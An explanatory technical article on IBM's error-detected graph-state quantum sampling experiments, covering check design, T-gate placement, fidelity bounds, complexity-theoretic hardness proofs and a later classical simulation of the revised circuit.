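To find which errors a check detects, the program starts from the ancilla's final measurement and works backwards, recording the equivalent Pauli operator at each place in the circuit. Martiel and colleagues call this record the back-cumulant. In the one-gate example, it has a Z on the data qubit before the Hadamard gate and an X after.

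An error flips the ancilla if it anticommutes with the record, meaning that applying the two in the opposite order gives a minus sign. Different Pauli operators on the same qubit anticommute. A check therefore detects an X error where the record has Y or Z, and misses it where the record has X or nothing. Delfosse and Paetznick proved that working backwards from the measurement gives the same answer as following the error forwards:

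$$[\overrightarrow{F}, G] = [F, \overleftarrow{G}].$$

Here $F$ is the error, $G$ is the measured operator, and the arrows show which of them moves through the circuit. The bracket is 0 if the two operators commute and 1 if they anticommute. Moving $G$ backward through the circuit saves a great deal of computation, because one pass covers every possible error.

The outcomes of all the checks form the syndrome. A run with an all-zero syndrome can still contain errors. Some errors aren't covered by any check. Also, if two errors would each flip the same ancilla, their effects on it cancel, and the pair goes undetected unless it flips a different ancilla.

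### Where the T gates can go

If the team had put the T gates in first, each one would have restricted the choice of checks. IBM's tutorial warns that the number of valid checks shrinks quickly as a circuit gains non-Clifford gates. So the team chose the checks first and then looked for places where a T gate would not affect them. The condition is

$$[Z_w, \overleftarrow{B}(C, q_i)] = 0 \quad \text{for every check } i,$$

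where $Z_w$ is a Z operator at place $w$ and $\overleftarrow{B}(C, q_i)$ is the record of the check that uses ancilla $q_i$ in circuit $C$. In other words, at the place where the T gate goes, each record must have either a Z or nothing. This is what allowed a T gate before the Hadamard gate in the one-qubit example but not after it. A T gate is a combination of doing nothing and applying Z, so it satisfies the same condition as a Z operator.

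The team considered only places directly after a CZ gate. It then removed T gates that would not make the circuit any harder to simulate:

- Some can move back to the start of the circuit, where the qubits are at 0 and the gate does nothing.
- Some can move forward to the final measurement, where the gate can't change any probabilities.
- Some pairs are equivalent to two T gates in the same place. These would combine into an S gate, which is a Clifford gate, so the team removed one of the two.

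This left 314 T gates in the revised circuit, few compared with the 4,672 outputs of the main computation's 2,336 CZ gates. Martiel and colleagues tested whether restricting where T gates could go made the state easier to simulate. They used stabilizer entropy, a measure of how far a state is from anything Clifford gates can produce, and found no meaningful difference from placing the T gates freely.

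Catching errors conflicts with adding T gates, because a T gate can go only where a Z error would be undetectable. If the checks detected every Z error, there would be nowhere to put a T gate. The T gates should add very little noise, because the control software on IBM's machines implements them by adjusting the phase of later pulses, without using a physical pulse for the gate itself.

In this arrangement, the circuit has the same checks with or without its T gates. The team uses this to set a lower bound on the full circuit's fidelity, which is too hard to measure directly.

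### What the checks achieved

The chip had room for 19 ancillas next to the chosen ring. In simulations, some of the checks detected no errors that the others had missed, and they slightly lowered the fidelity by introducing hook errors. The team removed seven ancillas and kept 12, which together detect 93% of first-order errors, in which only one thing goes wrong in the whole circuit.

The team kept only the runs with an all-zero syndrome, a step known as post-selection. This gave a fidelity of 0.38 for the Clifford version of the revised circuit, which omits the T gates. The team measured a fidelity of 0.0029 for the circuit without checks or T gates, so the full procedure improved the fidelity by a factor of 131.

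The standard error of the lower figure is 0.0005, so that factor could be anywhere from about 100 to 200. The two runs also differed in more than the checks, since the version without them was shorter and needed a different calibration. But even a factor of 100 would be a very large improvement. If errors occur independently, a fidelity of 0.0029 corresponds to an average of about six errors per run, and 0.38 to about one.

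In simulations, the surviving runs had an effective error rate of about 0.0002 per CZ gate, roughly a tenth of the physical rate. At that rate, the chance of no errors in all 2,336 gates is 63%, compared with 1.5% at the physical rate. The improvement comes entirely from discarding runs, not from better gates.

The team kept only about 1 in 2,600 runs of the circuit with error checks and discarded the rest. The rate of usable samples was 990 times lower than in the version without checks. The two figures differ mainly because the team also discarded runs from that version. Only 41% of those runs passed a separate test, which measures neighbouring qubits to look for errors that are correlated over time.

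PostQuantum gives most of the corresponding figures for the first circuit, which had more ancillas. The fidelities in the last row come from Martiel and colleagues.

| | First circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Data qubits | 70 | 64 |
| Ancillas | 27 | 12 |
| CZ gates in the main computation | 2,415 | 2,336 |
| CZ gates for the checks | 454 | 308 |
| Runs kept | About 1 in 1,700 | About 1 in 2,600 |
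| Fall in sampling rate | 860-fold | 990-fold |
| Fidelity without T gates | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Superconducting machines are fast enough that discarding many runs is practical. The team ran the revised circuit about 3.5 million times to collect 1,389 usable strings. Martiel and colleagues say that even after the 990-fold slowdown, their machine produces samples faster than trapped-ion or neutral-atom machines.

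### Error detection or error correction?

The paper describes this method as error detection. IBM's press release about the first circuit, however, said that scientists had "used a new error correction method to encode 70 logical qubits", and called the experiment one of the largest known demonstrations of error correction. The University of Chicago also used the phrase "new error correction method". IBM's tutorial classifies the technique more carefully, between full error correction and error mitigation, a group of lighter methods for reducing the effect of noise on results.

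Error correction usually means repairing errors so that the computation can continue. Delfosse and Paetznick list three things it needs: a circuit that measures the checks, a procedure that turns the measurements into a syndrome, and a decoder that uses the syndrome to choose a repair. IBM's experiment has the first two but no decoder, and adding one would not be enough to correct the errors. Twelve checks can produce only 4,096 syndromes, while each of the 2,644 CZ gates can have any of 15 Pauli errors, nearly 40,000 in total. Some of these errors have the same effect, but a syndrome would still seldom identify even a single error, and a typical run has several.

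The term "logical qubit" is easier to defend. It usually refers to a qubit of information stored across several physical qubits to protect it from errors. In the standard theory, $n$ physical qubits with $r$ independent checks contain $n - r$ logical qubits. By that count, the first circuit had 97 − 27 = 70 logical qubits, the number in the press release, and the revised one has 76 − 12 = 64.

PostQuantum describes the 70 logical qubits as "error-detected data qubits", whereas many readers would take "logical qubits" to mean qubits that a machine can keep repairing during a long computation. It also points out that the experiment did not show error rates falling as the code gets stronger, which is one of the main things researchers look for in error correction. Effective error rates were about ten times lower than physical ones, as the press release says, but only in the small fraction of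 runs that survived.

The distinction matters most for larger circuits. If errors strike independently and the hardware stays the same, doubling the number of gates squares the chance that a run survives, so one in 2,600 would become one in 6.8 million. At the experiment's speed of roughly 4,000 runs per second, the machine would produce one usable string every half hour. Doubling both the qubits and the layers would quadruple the number of gates, and each usable string would take more than three centuries.

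Martiel and Javadi-Abhari give the sampling overhead of error detection as about $1/F$, where $F$ is the fidelity without checks. That fidelity falls exponentially as circuits grow, so the overhead rises exponentially. Better gates would delay this problem but not remove it. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone is "not scalable indefinitely" and suggest that spacetime codes or other codes could support full error correction on better hardware.

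Some computations can use error detection without discarding runs. In *Error detection without post-selection in adaptive quantum circuits* (2025), Chertkov, Potter and colleagues simulated a physical system whose parts randomly reset. When their checks found an error, they turned it into one of these resets, so it became part of the simulation. IBM's sampling task has no random resets that an error could be turned into, because every run is supposed to carry out the same circuit.

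## Proofs that the sampling task is hard in general

Error detection restricts where the T gates can go, but the hardness proofs in the IBM and Chicago paper start from a less restricted design, in which every qubit can rotate by any angle after every layer of two-qubit gates.

Nobody knows how to prove that one particular 64-qubit computation is slow for every classical method. Theorists instead study a family of circuits of every size, and show that a fast classical method for the family would solve problems that almost everyone believes are intractable. Martiel and colleagues prove one result of this kind about the hardest circuits in their family and another about typical circuits. Neither result is strong enough to show that imperfect sampling is hard, and this is also unproven for RCS.

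### A pattern that can carry out any quantum computation

Each circuit in the family acts on $n$ qubits arranged in a row. Layers of Hadamard gates alternate with brickwork layers of CZ gates, and after each CZ layer every qubit gets a rotation $R_Z(\alpha) = e^{i\alpha Z}$. This rotation turns the amplitude of 1 relative to the amplitude of 0, and its angle can differ for every qubit and layer. An S gate is a quarter turn and a T gate is an eighth of a turn. A $\sqrt{X}$ gate is equivalent to a Hadamard gate between two quarter turns, so IBM's circuits fit this pattern apart from their final layer of single-qubit gates.

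Martiel and colleagues prove that the family is universal, which means that with enough layers and the right angles it can carry out any quantum computation. They first set every angle to zero and look at the repeating unit

$$G = CZ_{\text{odd}}\, H^{\otimes n}\, CZ_{\text{even}}\, H^{\otimes n},$$

where the two CZ layers are the two alternating rows of bricks. Each time a Pauli operator passes through $G$, it can pick up extra operators on nearby qubits. These move along the chain and eventually drop off the end. After a number of repetitions $q$ that grows in proportion to $n$, every operator is back where it started, so $G^q$ does nothing.

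The team then switches on one rotation at a time. With two qubits there is only one pair to join, so $G$ is a layer of Hadamards, a CZ gate and another layer of Hadamards. Two copies of $G$ cancel completely. A single rotation on the first qubit changes this, and its effect depends on where it goes:

| Place of the rotation | What the whole circuit now does |
|---|---|
| After the last Hadamards | Rotates the first qubit about Z |
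| After the first Hadamards | Rotates the first qubit about X |
| Between the two copies of $G$ | Applies $e^{i\alpha Z_1 X_2}$, which can entangle the qubits |

Z and X rotations together can make any single-qubit gate. Adding an entangling gate between neighbouring qubits makes it possible to build any computation one gate at a time. The team extends this argument from the open chain to the ring.

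This is a very slow way to compute. On an open chain of 70 qubits, $G$ has to repeat at least 128 times before it cancels, which takes 256 CZ layers, whereas the first circuit had only 70 layers. But the proof requires only that the number of layers grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$ (polynomial growth).

### Counting problems and the polynomial hierarchy

A universal family can encode counting problems in its output probabilities. Suppose that a logical formula has $n$ yes-or-no variables, and that $N$ of the $2^n$ possible settings make it true. A quantum circuit can give all the settings equal amplitudes, flip the sign of those that make the formula true, and apply a Hadamard gate to each qubit. The probability of reading all zeros is then

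$$p = \left(1 - \frac{2N}{2^n}\right)^2.$$

With three variables, $p$ is 1/4 if two settings make the formula true and 1/16 if three do. Anyone who could compute $p$ exactly could work out $N$. (The counts $N$ and $2^n - N$ give the same $p$, but adding an extra variable that must also be true removes the ambiguity.)

Counting problems like this one make up the class #P, pronounced "sharp P". The better-known class NP contains problems about whether any solution exists. Counting solutions is at least as hard, since the count shows whether any exist, and it is probably much harder. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in #P. Martiel and colleagues conclude that computing the output probabilities of their family is #P-hard.

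This does not show that the quantum computer has an advantage. Researchers don't expect quantum computers to solve #P-hard problems either, and running the circuit produces strings rather than probabilities. Theorists still have to show that producing the strings is hard for a classical computer.

The proofs use the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes of increasingly hard problems. A typical problem on the first rung is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true. On the second rung, it is to decide whether some setting of half the variables makes the formula true however an opponent sets the other half. This is like deciding whether a chess player has a move that beats every reply, and each higher rung adds another move. If two neighbouring rungs were equally hard, all the rungs above would be no harder, and the hierarchy would collapse to that level. Nobody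 has ruled this out, but most complexity theorists think it very unlikely.

A classical program that sampled exactly from every circuit in the family would cause such a collapse. The program's randomness comes from coin tosses, so the probability of a string is the share of toss sequences that produce it. A theorem by Larry Stockmeyer, which *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) applies to quantum circuits, shows that a machine at a low level of the hierarchy could estimate that share to within a small percentage. For the hardest circuits, even this estimate is #P-hard. A machine at a low level could therefore solve #P problems, and by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda the whole hierarchy would collapse to a low level. The argument doesn't apply to a quantum computer, because its randomness doesn't come from coin tosses.

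Martiel and colleagues reach the same conclusion by imagining computers that can keep only the runs with a chosen outcome, however rare. The experiment also uses this technique, called post-selection, but the imagined computers can discard any number of runs. With this power, a quantum computer could solve counting problems, while a classical computer could solve only problems in a low level of the polynomial hierarchy. An exact classical sampler would make the two equally powerful.

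### From the hardest circuit to a typical one

The argument so far rules out only a program that works for every choice of angles. A program could fail on a few contrived circuits and still handle almost all of the random ones. *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (2018), by Adam Bouland, Bill Fefferman and colleagues, addressed this problem for RCS by adapting an older argument about the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. Martiel and colleagues apply the same technique to their own family of circuits.

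Suppose that a fast program computes the probability of a string correctly for most random choices of angles. A theorist could use it to find the probability for the hardest circuit:

1. The theorist takes the hard circuit's angles $\alpha_j^*$, picks a random $\beta_j$ for each one, and sets the angles to $\alpha_j(\theta) = \alpha_j^* + (1-\theta)\beta_j$. At $\theta = 0$ the angles are completely random, and at $\theta = 1$ they are those of the hard circuit.
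2. The theorist picks many values of $\theta$ close to 0. With $M$ rotations, the distribution of these circuits differs from that of truly random ones by at most $M\theta$, so the program should get most of them right.
3. To make the probability a polynomial in $\theta$, the theorist cuts off the power series for each rotation after the term of order $K$. The polynomial has a degree of at most $2MK$.
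4. The theorist runs the program at every chosen value of $\theta$ and finds the polynomial that fits most of the answers.
5. The value of this polynomial at $\theta = 1$ is almost exactly the hard circuit's probability.

Step 4 works even though some answers are wrong. Suppose the polynomial is a straight line and the program gives 3, 5, 7, 0, 11, 13 and 4 at the points 1 to 7. The line $2x + 1$ passes through five of the seven points. No other line passes through five, because two different lines share at most one point. The theorist can therefore ignore the 0 and the 4.

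An algorithm by Elwyn Berlekamp and Lloyd Welch does this efficiently for polynomials of any degree $d$ if more than $(L+d)/2$ of the $L$ answers are correct. Martiel and colleagues take $L = 6d+1$ points and assume the program is right for at least 8/9 of the circuits. Then at least two thirds of the random choices in step 1 give enough correct answers. A fast program of this kind would therefore solve a #P-hard problem.

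A rotation with a shortened power series, as used in step 3, is not quite a valid quantum gate, so the main theorem is about circuits that no machine could run exactly. *Quantum supremacy and random circuits* (2019), by Ramis Movassagh, avoids this problem in RCS by using a different path from the random circuit to the hard one, on which every gate remains valid. Martiel and colleagues note that their technique also works for real circuits if the program's answers are accurate to within $2^{-\text{poly}(n)}$, where $\text{poly}(n)$ is some polynomial in $n$.

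### The precision that sampling needs

No real device samples exactly, so a useful theorem has to allow some error. Theorists measure this error by total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all strings, of the absolute differences between two samplers' probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical samplers to 1 for samplers that never produce the same string.

If a classical sampler is within distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal, its errors add up to at most $2\varepsilon$ across $2^n$ strings. A few strings might have large errors, but a randomly chosen string will probably have an error of around $\varepsilon/2^n$. Stockmeyer's theorem would then turn the sampler into a method for estimating typical probabilities to within about $2^{-n}/\text{poly}(n)$. To show that approximate sampling is hard, theorists need to prove that estimates this rough are already #P-hard.

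Most strings have a probability of around $2^{-n}$, so a program that always answers $2^{-n}$ is typically wrong by about that much. The missing theorem would show that doing only polynomially better than this guess is #P-hard. The existing proofs are a long way from showing this. They apply only to programs that are exponentially more accurate, because they extend a polynomial far beyond the points where the program gave answers. If the polynomial has degree ten and the points lie between 0 and 0.1, small errors in the answers can grow by a factor of $3 \times 10^{15}$ when it is extended to 1. The revised circuit's layout has 4,672 places for rotations, so the bound on the degree would be at least 9,344.

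Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open question for both their task and RCS. They can show that sampling to within a distance of $1/\text{poly}(n)$ is hard for typical circuits only by assuming both that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse and that the rougher estimates are #P-hard.

Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. *Noise and the frontier of quantum supremacy* (2021) gives a proof for RCS that allows exponentially small errors. *Quantum advantage from random geometrically-two-local Hamiltonian dynamics* (2025) gives a version of the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm that works with approximate answers. But even if the algorithm tolerates errors, they still grow when the theorist extends the curve.

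The same difficulty affects boson sampling, in which photons pass through a network of mirrors and beam splitters. *Boson sampling beyond the dilute regime* (2026) calls it the "robustness gap". In August, *Proof of the hiding conjecture for Gaussian boson sampling* (2026) proved a different conjecture about a variant of the task, but its hardness argument still depends on an unproven assumption about estimation. In November, *The computational complexity of bosonic Lindbladian fixed points* (2026) still assumed the original boson-sampling conjecture.

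### What the proofs leave out

The theorem about typical circuits applies to circuits whose angles are drawn at random from the whole circle. IBM's circuits use only multiples of an eighth of a turn, which such a draw would almost never produce. Special angles can make sampling easy, as they do for the Clifford circuits in the same family. The theorem also rules out only fast programs that succeed on at least 8/9 of random circuits, so a fast program that works on half of them could still exist.

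The revised circuit's 314 T gates fill only about 7% of the places for rotations, and the proofs do not include the error checks that limit the choice of places. These differences mattered in November 2026, when Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, sampled the revised circuit on eight graphics processors in about the time the quantum computer had taken. Classical computers can therefore now sample the revised circuit as well as the original.

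Qiu and colleagues attribute their success to the position of the T gates. The checks leave little room for T gates early in the circuit, so only one of the 314 is in the first 50 layers and 278 are in the last ten. T gates near the end add little computation to their method. When they ignored the checks and moved T gates to random places in the first half, six early T gates were enough to make the circuit too hard for their program to simulate. A circuit with random angles everywhere, as in the proofs, would be much harder for this method. IBM and Chicago have since posted a third circuit with 35 T gates in its first 35 layers, which Qiu and colleagues could not simulate.

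The first circuit was easy for a different reason. The method that Manabe and colleagues used takes the same amount of computation whatever the rotation angles are, so it would have worked equally well on a 70-qubit open chain with completely random angles, which is the kind of circuit the proofs describe.

This doesn't contradict the proofs, which are about how the required computation grows and set no minimum for any particular size. Even a proof that every classical method takes at least $2^{n/100}$ steps for $n$ qubits would guarantee only two steps at 70 qubits. The method's largest array has about $2^{d/2}$ entries for a circuit of depth $d$. That is manageable at 70 layers, but at 140 layers the array would be 34 billion times larger. If depth grows along with the number of qubits, the computation grows exponentially, as the proofs would suggest.

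Noise creates another gap, because a fidelity $F$ guarantees only that the machine's output is within a distance of $\sqrt{1-F}$ of the ideal. For the revised circuit's certified fidelity of 0.349, that distance is 0.81. Coin tosses are closer than that, at about 0.37 from a typical Porter-Thomas distribution. The fidelity is good evidence about the quantum state, but it does not place the output strings within the small distance that the sampling conjecture covers. A proof of the conjecture would therefore not directly show that IBM's actual output was hard to imitate.

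*Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling* (2026) deals with noisy output directly. It proves that, assuming another conjecture, estimating noisy probabilities to within a small multiple of $2^{-n}$ is #P-hard for certain circuit layouts. However, the result is about RCS, and it requires the classical program to handle a range of noise levels, while an experiment has only one.

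If hardware error rates stay fixed while circuits grow, classical computers may even have the advantage in theory. Qiu and colleagues point out that polynomial-time classical algorithms exist for sampling from noisy random circuits. Post-selection doesn't necessarily solve this, because they show that if errors are independent, at least a fraction $2^{-r}$ of runs will always pass $r$ checks, since combinations of errors can cancel in the syndrome. If the circuit grows without added checks, some runs will still pass, but their fidelity will fall.

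### "The same hardness criteria as RCS"

IBM stated in its press release that the researchers had proved that their task "retains the same hardness criteria as RCS". This describes the theorems fairly, since both tasks have a proof for the hardest circuits and a proof for typical circuits that applies only at extreme precision, and neither has a proof for approximate sampling. But a casual reader could easily take it to mean that someone has proved the experiment's task to be hard, or as hard as RCS. IBM worded its blog post more carefully, referring to hardness guarantees "under assumptions similar to those used for RCS".

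The two unproven conjectures are similar, but they concern different sets of random circuits, so a proof of one might not settle the other. RCS experiments also run circuits of a fixed size on noisy hardware, so the theorems don't cover them either. But their designers can put non-Clifford gates anywhere in the circuit, whereas IBM's error checks keep most of the T gates near the end, where Qiu and colleagues could handle them with little computation.

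## How the accuracy of an unsimulable circuit is bounded

A proof that a task is hard says nothing about how well a real machine performed it. That depends on the fidelity, which nobody can practically measure for a state made with hundreds of T gates. Martiel and colleagues instead measure the fidelity of the same circuit without its T gates, and then work out how far the T gates could lower it. If $F_1$ is the fidelity of the Clifford circuit and $F_2$ that of the doped circuit, their bound is

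$$F_2 \ge F_1 - \Pr(\text{harmless} \mid \text{accepted}).$$

Both fidelities are for runs that pass the checks. The last term is the share of those runs in which errors occurred but left the Clifford state undamaged. The team estimates this share at about 1% for the revised circuit.

### Measuring the fidelity of a Clifford circuit

The two-qubit state with amplitude $1/\sqrt{2}$ for both 00 and 11 always gives matching bits, with or without a Hadamard gate on each qubit just before the measurement. If a 0 counts as +1 and a 1 as −1, the product of the two results is +1 in both cases, written $ZZ = +1$ without the Hadamard gates and $XX = +1$ with them. Measuring Y on both qubits always gives opposite results, so $YY = -1$.

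Pauli products like these, whose outcomes are certain, are the state's stabilizers. A classical computer tracks them when it simulates a Clifford circuit. At the start, each qubit has $Z = +1$. Each Clifford gate turns a Pauli product into a single other Pauli product, sometimes with a minus sign, so the outcomes stay certain.

The fidelity is the average of all these outcomes, each multiplied by its predicted sign. For the two-qubit state,

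$$F = \frac{1 + \langle XX\rangle + \langle ZZ\rangle - \langle YY\rangle}{4},$$

where the brackets mean an average over many runs and the 1 comes from measuring nothing. A perfect state gives 1. If an error flips the sign of the amplitude of 11, then $XX$ becomes −1 and $YY$ becomes +1, and the fidelity is 0.

A 64-qubit state has $2^{64}$ stabilizers, far too many to measure, but a random selection is enough. In an opinion poll, the margin of error depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. Similarly, each stabilizer's average lies between −1 and +1 however many qubits there are, so the number of stabilizers needed depends only on the desired precision. This method is direct fidelity estimation (DFE), which two groups of physicists published in 2011. For each stabilizer, the procedure is as follows:

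1. A computer multiplies a random subset of 64 basic stabilizers. The result assigns X, Y, Z or nothing to each qubit and predicts the sign of the product.
2. The machine runs the circuit with its checks, then applies single-qubit gates that turn each X or Y measurement into an ordinary readout.
3. The team discards runs that fail the checks and compares the product of the results with the prediction in the others.

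The team measured 80 stabilizers of the revised circuit, with 250,000 runs for each. About 96 runs per stabilizer survived, or 7,700 in all. The average stabilizer value was 0.38, with a standard error of 0.01, so the measured sign matched the prediction in about 69% of surviving runs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A misread bit can reverse the product, so readout errors lower this figure as if they were damage to the state. After correcting for them, the team estimates a fidelity of 0.55, but it uses the lower, uncorrected figure for the bound. In earlier work, Martiel and Javadi-Abhari also estimated the fidelity of stabilizer states on IBM chips and found that spacetime checks improved it by a factor of up to 236.

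DFE needs no assumptions about the noise, but it becomes impractical as T gates accumulate. A single T gate on the first qubit of the two-qubit state lowers the average of $XX$ from 1 to 0.71 and gives other products, such as $YX$, averages of the same size. Further T gates can spread the information over exponentially many products with tiny averages. Distinguishing an average of 0.01 from zero takes 10,000 times as many runs as distinguishing an average of 1. A classical computer would also have to work out beforehand which products to measure.

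### How T gates affect the errors

The bound treats noise as random Pauli errors at particular places and times in the circuit. Each run has a set of errors, possibly empty, that determines whether the run passes the checks.

The T gates do not change which sets pass. When an X error moves past a T gate, it adds a quarter turn about Z. The team put T gates only where the checks cannot detect such a turn, so the syndrome is the same as in the Clifford circuit.

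The T gates can, however, alter the damage that an undetected set of errors does. In the Clifford circuit, the damage is all or nothing. The errors combine into a single Pauli operator at the end of the circuit. If it leaves the sign of every stabilizer unchanged, the state is still correct and the errors are harmless. Otherwise it reverses exactly half of the signs, the average falls to zero, and the errors are harmful. The fidelity of the Clifford circuit is therefore

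$$F_1 = \Pr(\text{no error} \mid \text{accepted}) + \Pr(\text{harmless} \mid \text{accepted}).$$

In the doped circuit, runs without errors still produce the right state. Runs with errors might do anything, but their fidelity can't be negative, so

$$F_2 \ge \Pr(\text{no error} \mid \text{accepted}).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the bound. Errors that already spoil the Clifford state contribute nothing to $F_1$, so the T gates cannot make them worse. The only possible loss comes from errors that are harmless to the Clifford state but become harmful when the T gates are added.

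A one-qubit circuit shows both effects. A Hadamard gate acts on a qubit that starts in the state 0, a T gate may follow, and an error may then occur.

| Error | Fidelity without the T gate | Fidelity with the T gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

An X error swaps the amplitudes of 0 and 1. After the Hadamard gate, the amplitudes are equal, so the swap has no effect. The T gate makes them different, so the same error then halves the fidelity. The T gate also makes a Y error less damaging by the same amount.

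Suppose that 70% of runs have no error and each of the three kinds of error occurs in 10%. The fidelity is 0.8 both with and without the T gate, but the bound guarantees only 0.7 because it subtracts the whole share of X errors and leaves out the improvement with Y errors.

### Why harmless errors should be rare

One can check whether a set of errors is harmless by moving them all back to the start of the Clifford circuit and combining them. The qubits start at 0, where a Z has no effect, so the errors are harmless if no X or Y operators are left. In a random circuit, most errors spread over many qubits on the way back, and the X and Y operators all cancel only by coincidence.

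Martiel and colleagues count these coincidences for a circuit with $n$ qubits and about $n$ layers, which has roughly $n^2$ places for errors.

| Errors in the run | Share expected to be harmless | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One | About $1/n$ | Only errors near the start are systematically harmless |
| A few | About $1/n^2$ | Assumes that few errors produce the same pattern of X operators |
| Many | About $1/2^n$ | Expects the combined pattern to be effectively random |

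With two errors, for example, each must produce exactly the same pattern of X operators when moved back, so that the two patterns cancel. For any given first error, only a few of the roughly $n^2$ possible second errors should produce the same pattern as the first.

The paper presents the resulting decline as part of its main theorem, but the argument is partly heuristic. The inequality between $F_1$ and $F_2$ follows rigorously from its assumptions. The estimates in the table depend on plausible claims about random circuits. The team does not prove these claims for this family of circuits, but its simulations of circuits of different sizes agree with them.

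Post-selection also makes harmless errors more common among the surviving runs, because no check detects them. The revised circuit's checks catch 93% of single errors. If a harmless error accounts for one in a thousand of all single errors, it accounts for about one in 70 of the undetected ones. If the checks keep catching the same fraction as $n$ grows, the harmless share still shrinks at the same rate, but it is larger for any particular circuit.

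The team therefore estimated the share for the revised circuit by simulation, which is practical because the calculation involves only the Clifford circuit. A program draws random errors, keeps the sets that pass the checks, and tests whether each set is harmless. Across a range of error rates and mixtures of X, Y and Z errors, the largest possible loss of fidelity the team found was 0.010, with a standard error of 0.001. This estimate applies only to the simulated noise models, and other kinds of noise could cause a larger loss.

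### The arithmetic behind 0.349

Subtracting 0.010 from 0.38 would give 0.37, but both numbers are uncertain. The team uses a pessimistic value for each:

- The lower 97.5% confidence limit for the Clifford fidelity is $0.38 - 1.96 \times 0.01 \approx 0.360$.
- The upper 97.5% confidence limit for the loss is $0.010 + 1.96 \times 0.001 \approx 0.012$.

The difference is about 0.348 with these rounded figures, and the team reports 0.349. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%.

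The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The team also calculated a limit that does not depend on the shape of the distribution, using Hoeffding's inequality. Knowing only that each stabilizer's average lies between −1 and +1, the most one can say from 80 of them is that the true fidelity is probably no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{80}} \approx 0.27$$

below the measured one. That gives a Clifford fidelity of at least 0.11, again with 95% confidence. Getting this stricter margin down to 0.02 would take about 15,000 stabilizers.

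The large gap comes from allowing the unmeasured stabilizers to behave very differently from the measured ones. That seems unlikely here, because each harmful set of errors reverses half of the stabilizers and different errors reverse different halves, so with many kinds of error the effects largely average out. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation, but 0.349 depends on it.

### T gates made in software

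The bound also requires T gates that add no noise of their own. This is plausible on IBM's machines because a T gate, which is a 45-degree Z rotation, is not a physical operation there. The machine rotates a qubit about X or Y with a microwave pulse, whose phase sets the axis of rotation. A Z rotation followed by a pulse has the same effect as a pulse with a shifted phase followed by the Z rotation. Instead of performing the T gate, the control software therefore shifts the phase of every later pulse to that qubit by 45 degrees. Z rotations pass through the CZ gates unchanged, and any Z rotation left over at the end does not affect a 0-or-1 measurement.

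This is called a virtual Z gate. It uses no pulse, so there is nothing to miscalibrate and no extra time in which the qubit could lose its state. The remaining error comes from the oscillator that keeps the phase, which Martiel and colleagues put at less than $10^{-8}$. They also note that changing the phase of a pulse can change how noise affects the qubit during that pulse, but they ignore this effect for random circuits.

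The team's experimental evidence is that adding T gates did not measurably reduce the share of runs that survived. The survival rate was 0.0383% without T gates and 0.040% with them, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. Noisy T gates would sometimes cause X or Y errors, and some of those errors would trigger a check and lower the survival rate.

This test can rule out very noisy T gates, but it isn't sensitive enough to establish on its own that T gates are noiseless. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis of the first circuit, no check covered about 40% of the places where a T gate could go, so even X and Y errors there would go unnoticed. If the same were true of the revised circuit, and its T gates were as noisy as ordinary single-qubit gates (about 0.02%), the survival rate would fall by only around 2.5% of its value, which is less than the comparison's uncertainty of about 3%. The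 case for noiseless T gates therefore rests mainly on how the machine implements them.

The test can't detect Z errors even in principle. Every T gate is in a place where the checks miss Z errors, and a phase shift of the wrong size would cause one. Martiel and colleagues list this as one of two ways their method could fail. If the T gates caused only Z errors, the fidelity would drop without changing the syndromes. They consider this physically unrealistic and say they would have detected it in their validation runs, which measured fidelity with a few T gates and XEB with a moderate number.

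### Turning noise into Pauli errors

Sorting errors into harmless and harmful works only if they are random Pauli errors. Real gates also have systematic errors, called coherent errors. Suppose a gate always rotates a qubit one degree too far about Z. After 100 such gates, the qubit is off by 100 degrees, which is equivalent to a 59% chance of a Z error. If each gate instead caused a random Z error with the probability equivalent to a one-degree rotation, the chance of a Z error after 100 gates would be 0.8%. With coherent errors, the amplitudes for different sets of errors add up, so the probabilities in the derivation no longer describe what happens.

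The team deals with this by twirling, which randomizes the errors without changing the intended circuit. Before each CZ gate, the machine applies randomly chosen Pauli operators to the two qubits, and afterwards it applies the operators that undo their effect. An X on either side of an unwanted Z rotation reverses its direction, so the qubit turns one degree too far in some runs and one degree too little in others. Averaged over the random choices, the rotation by an angle of $2\theta$ becomes a Z error with probability $\sin^2\theta$:

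$$\rho \;\to\; \cos^2\theta\,\rho + \sin^2\theta\, Z\rho Z.$$

Martiel and colleagues prove a version of their bound for coherent noise. This version subtracts an extra term for the way the amplitudes combine, which is zero with perfect twirling. When they simulated coherent noise on a 16-qubit circuit with two checks, the loss of fidelity stayed within the original bound even without twirling. They attribute this to the randomness of the circuit.

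The twirling in the experiment was not perfect. The team used 50 random choices for each measurement, and on average about two runs per choice passed the checks. Some choices had no surviving runs, up to 14 of the 50 for a single stabilizer. The team pooled the surviving runs from all the choices and proved that the pooled average approaches the correct value as the number of choices grows.

The team also twirled each CZ gate separately, whereas researchers usually twirl a whole layer at once. The checks break up the regular layers, so the usual method would have added many single-qubit gates and more errors on the ancillas. Twirling gates separately leaves qubits idle for longer and may not fully randomize errors caused by interference between distant qubits. Pauli noise is therefore an approximation for this machine, though a much better one than without twirling.

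### Noise that matches the circuit

The inequality also assumes that the noise is the same with and without T gates. The team built one circuit with an adjustable Z rotation at each T position and set the angle to zero for the Clifford version. Both versions have the same timing, and the machine alternated between them during the experiment so that any drift would affect them similarly.

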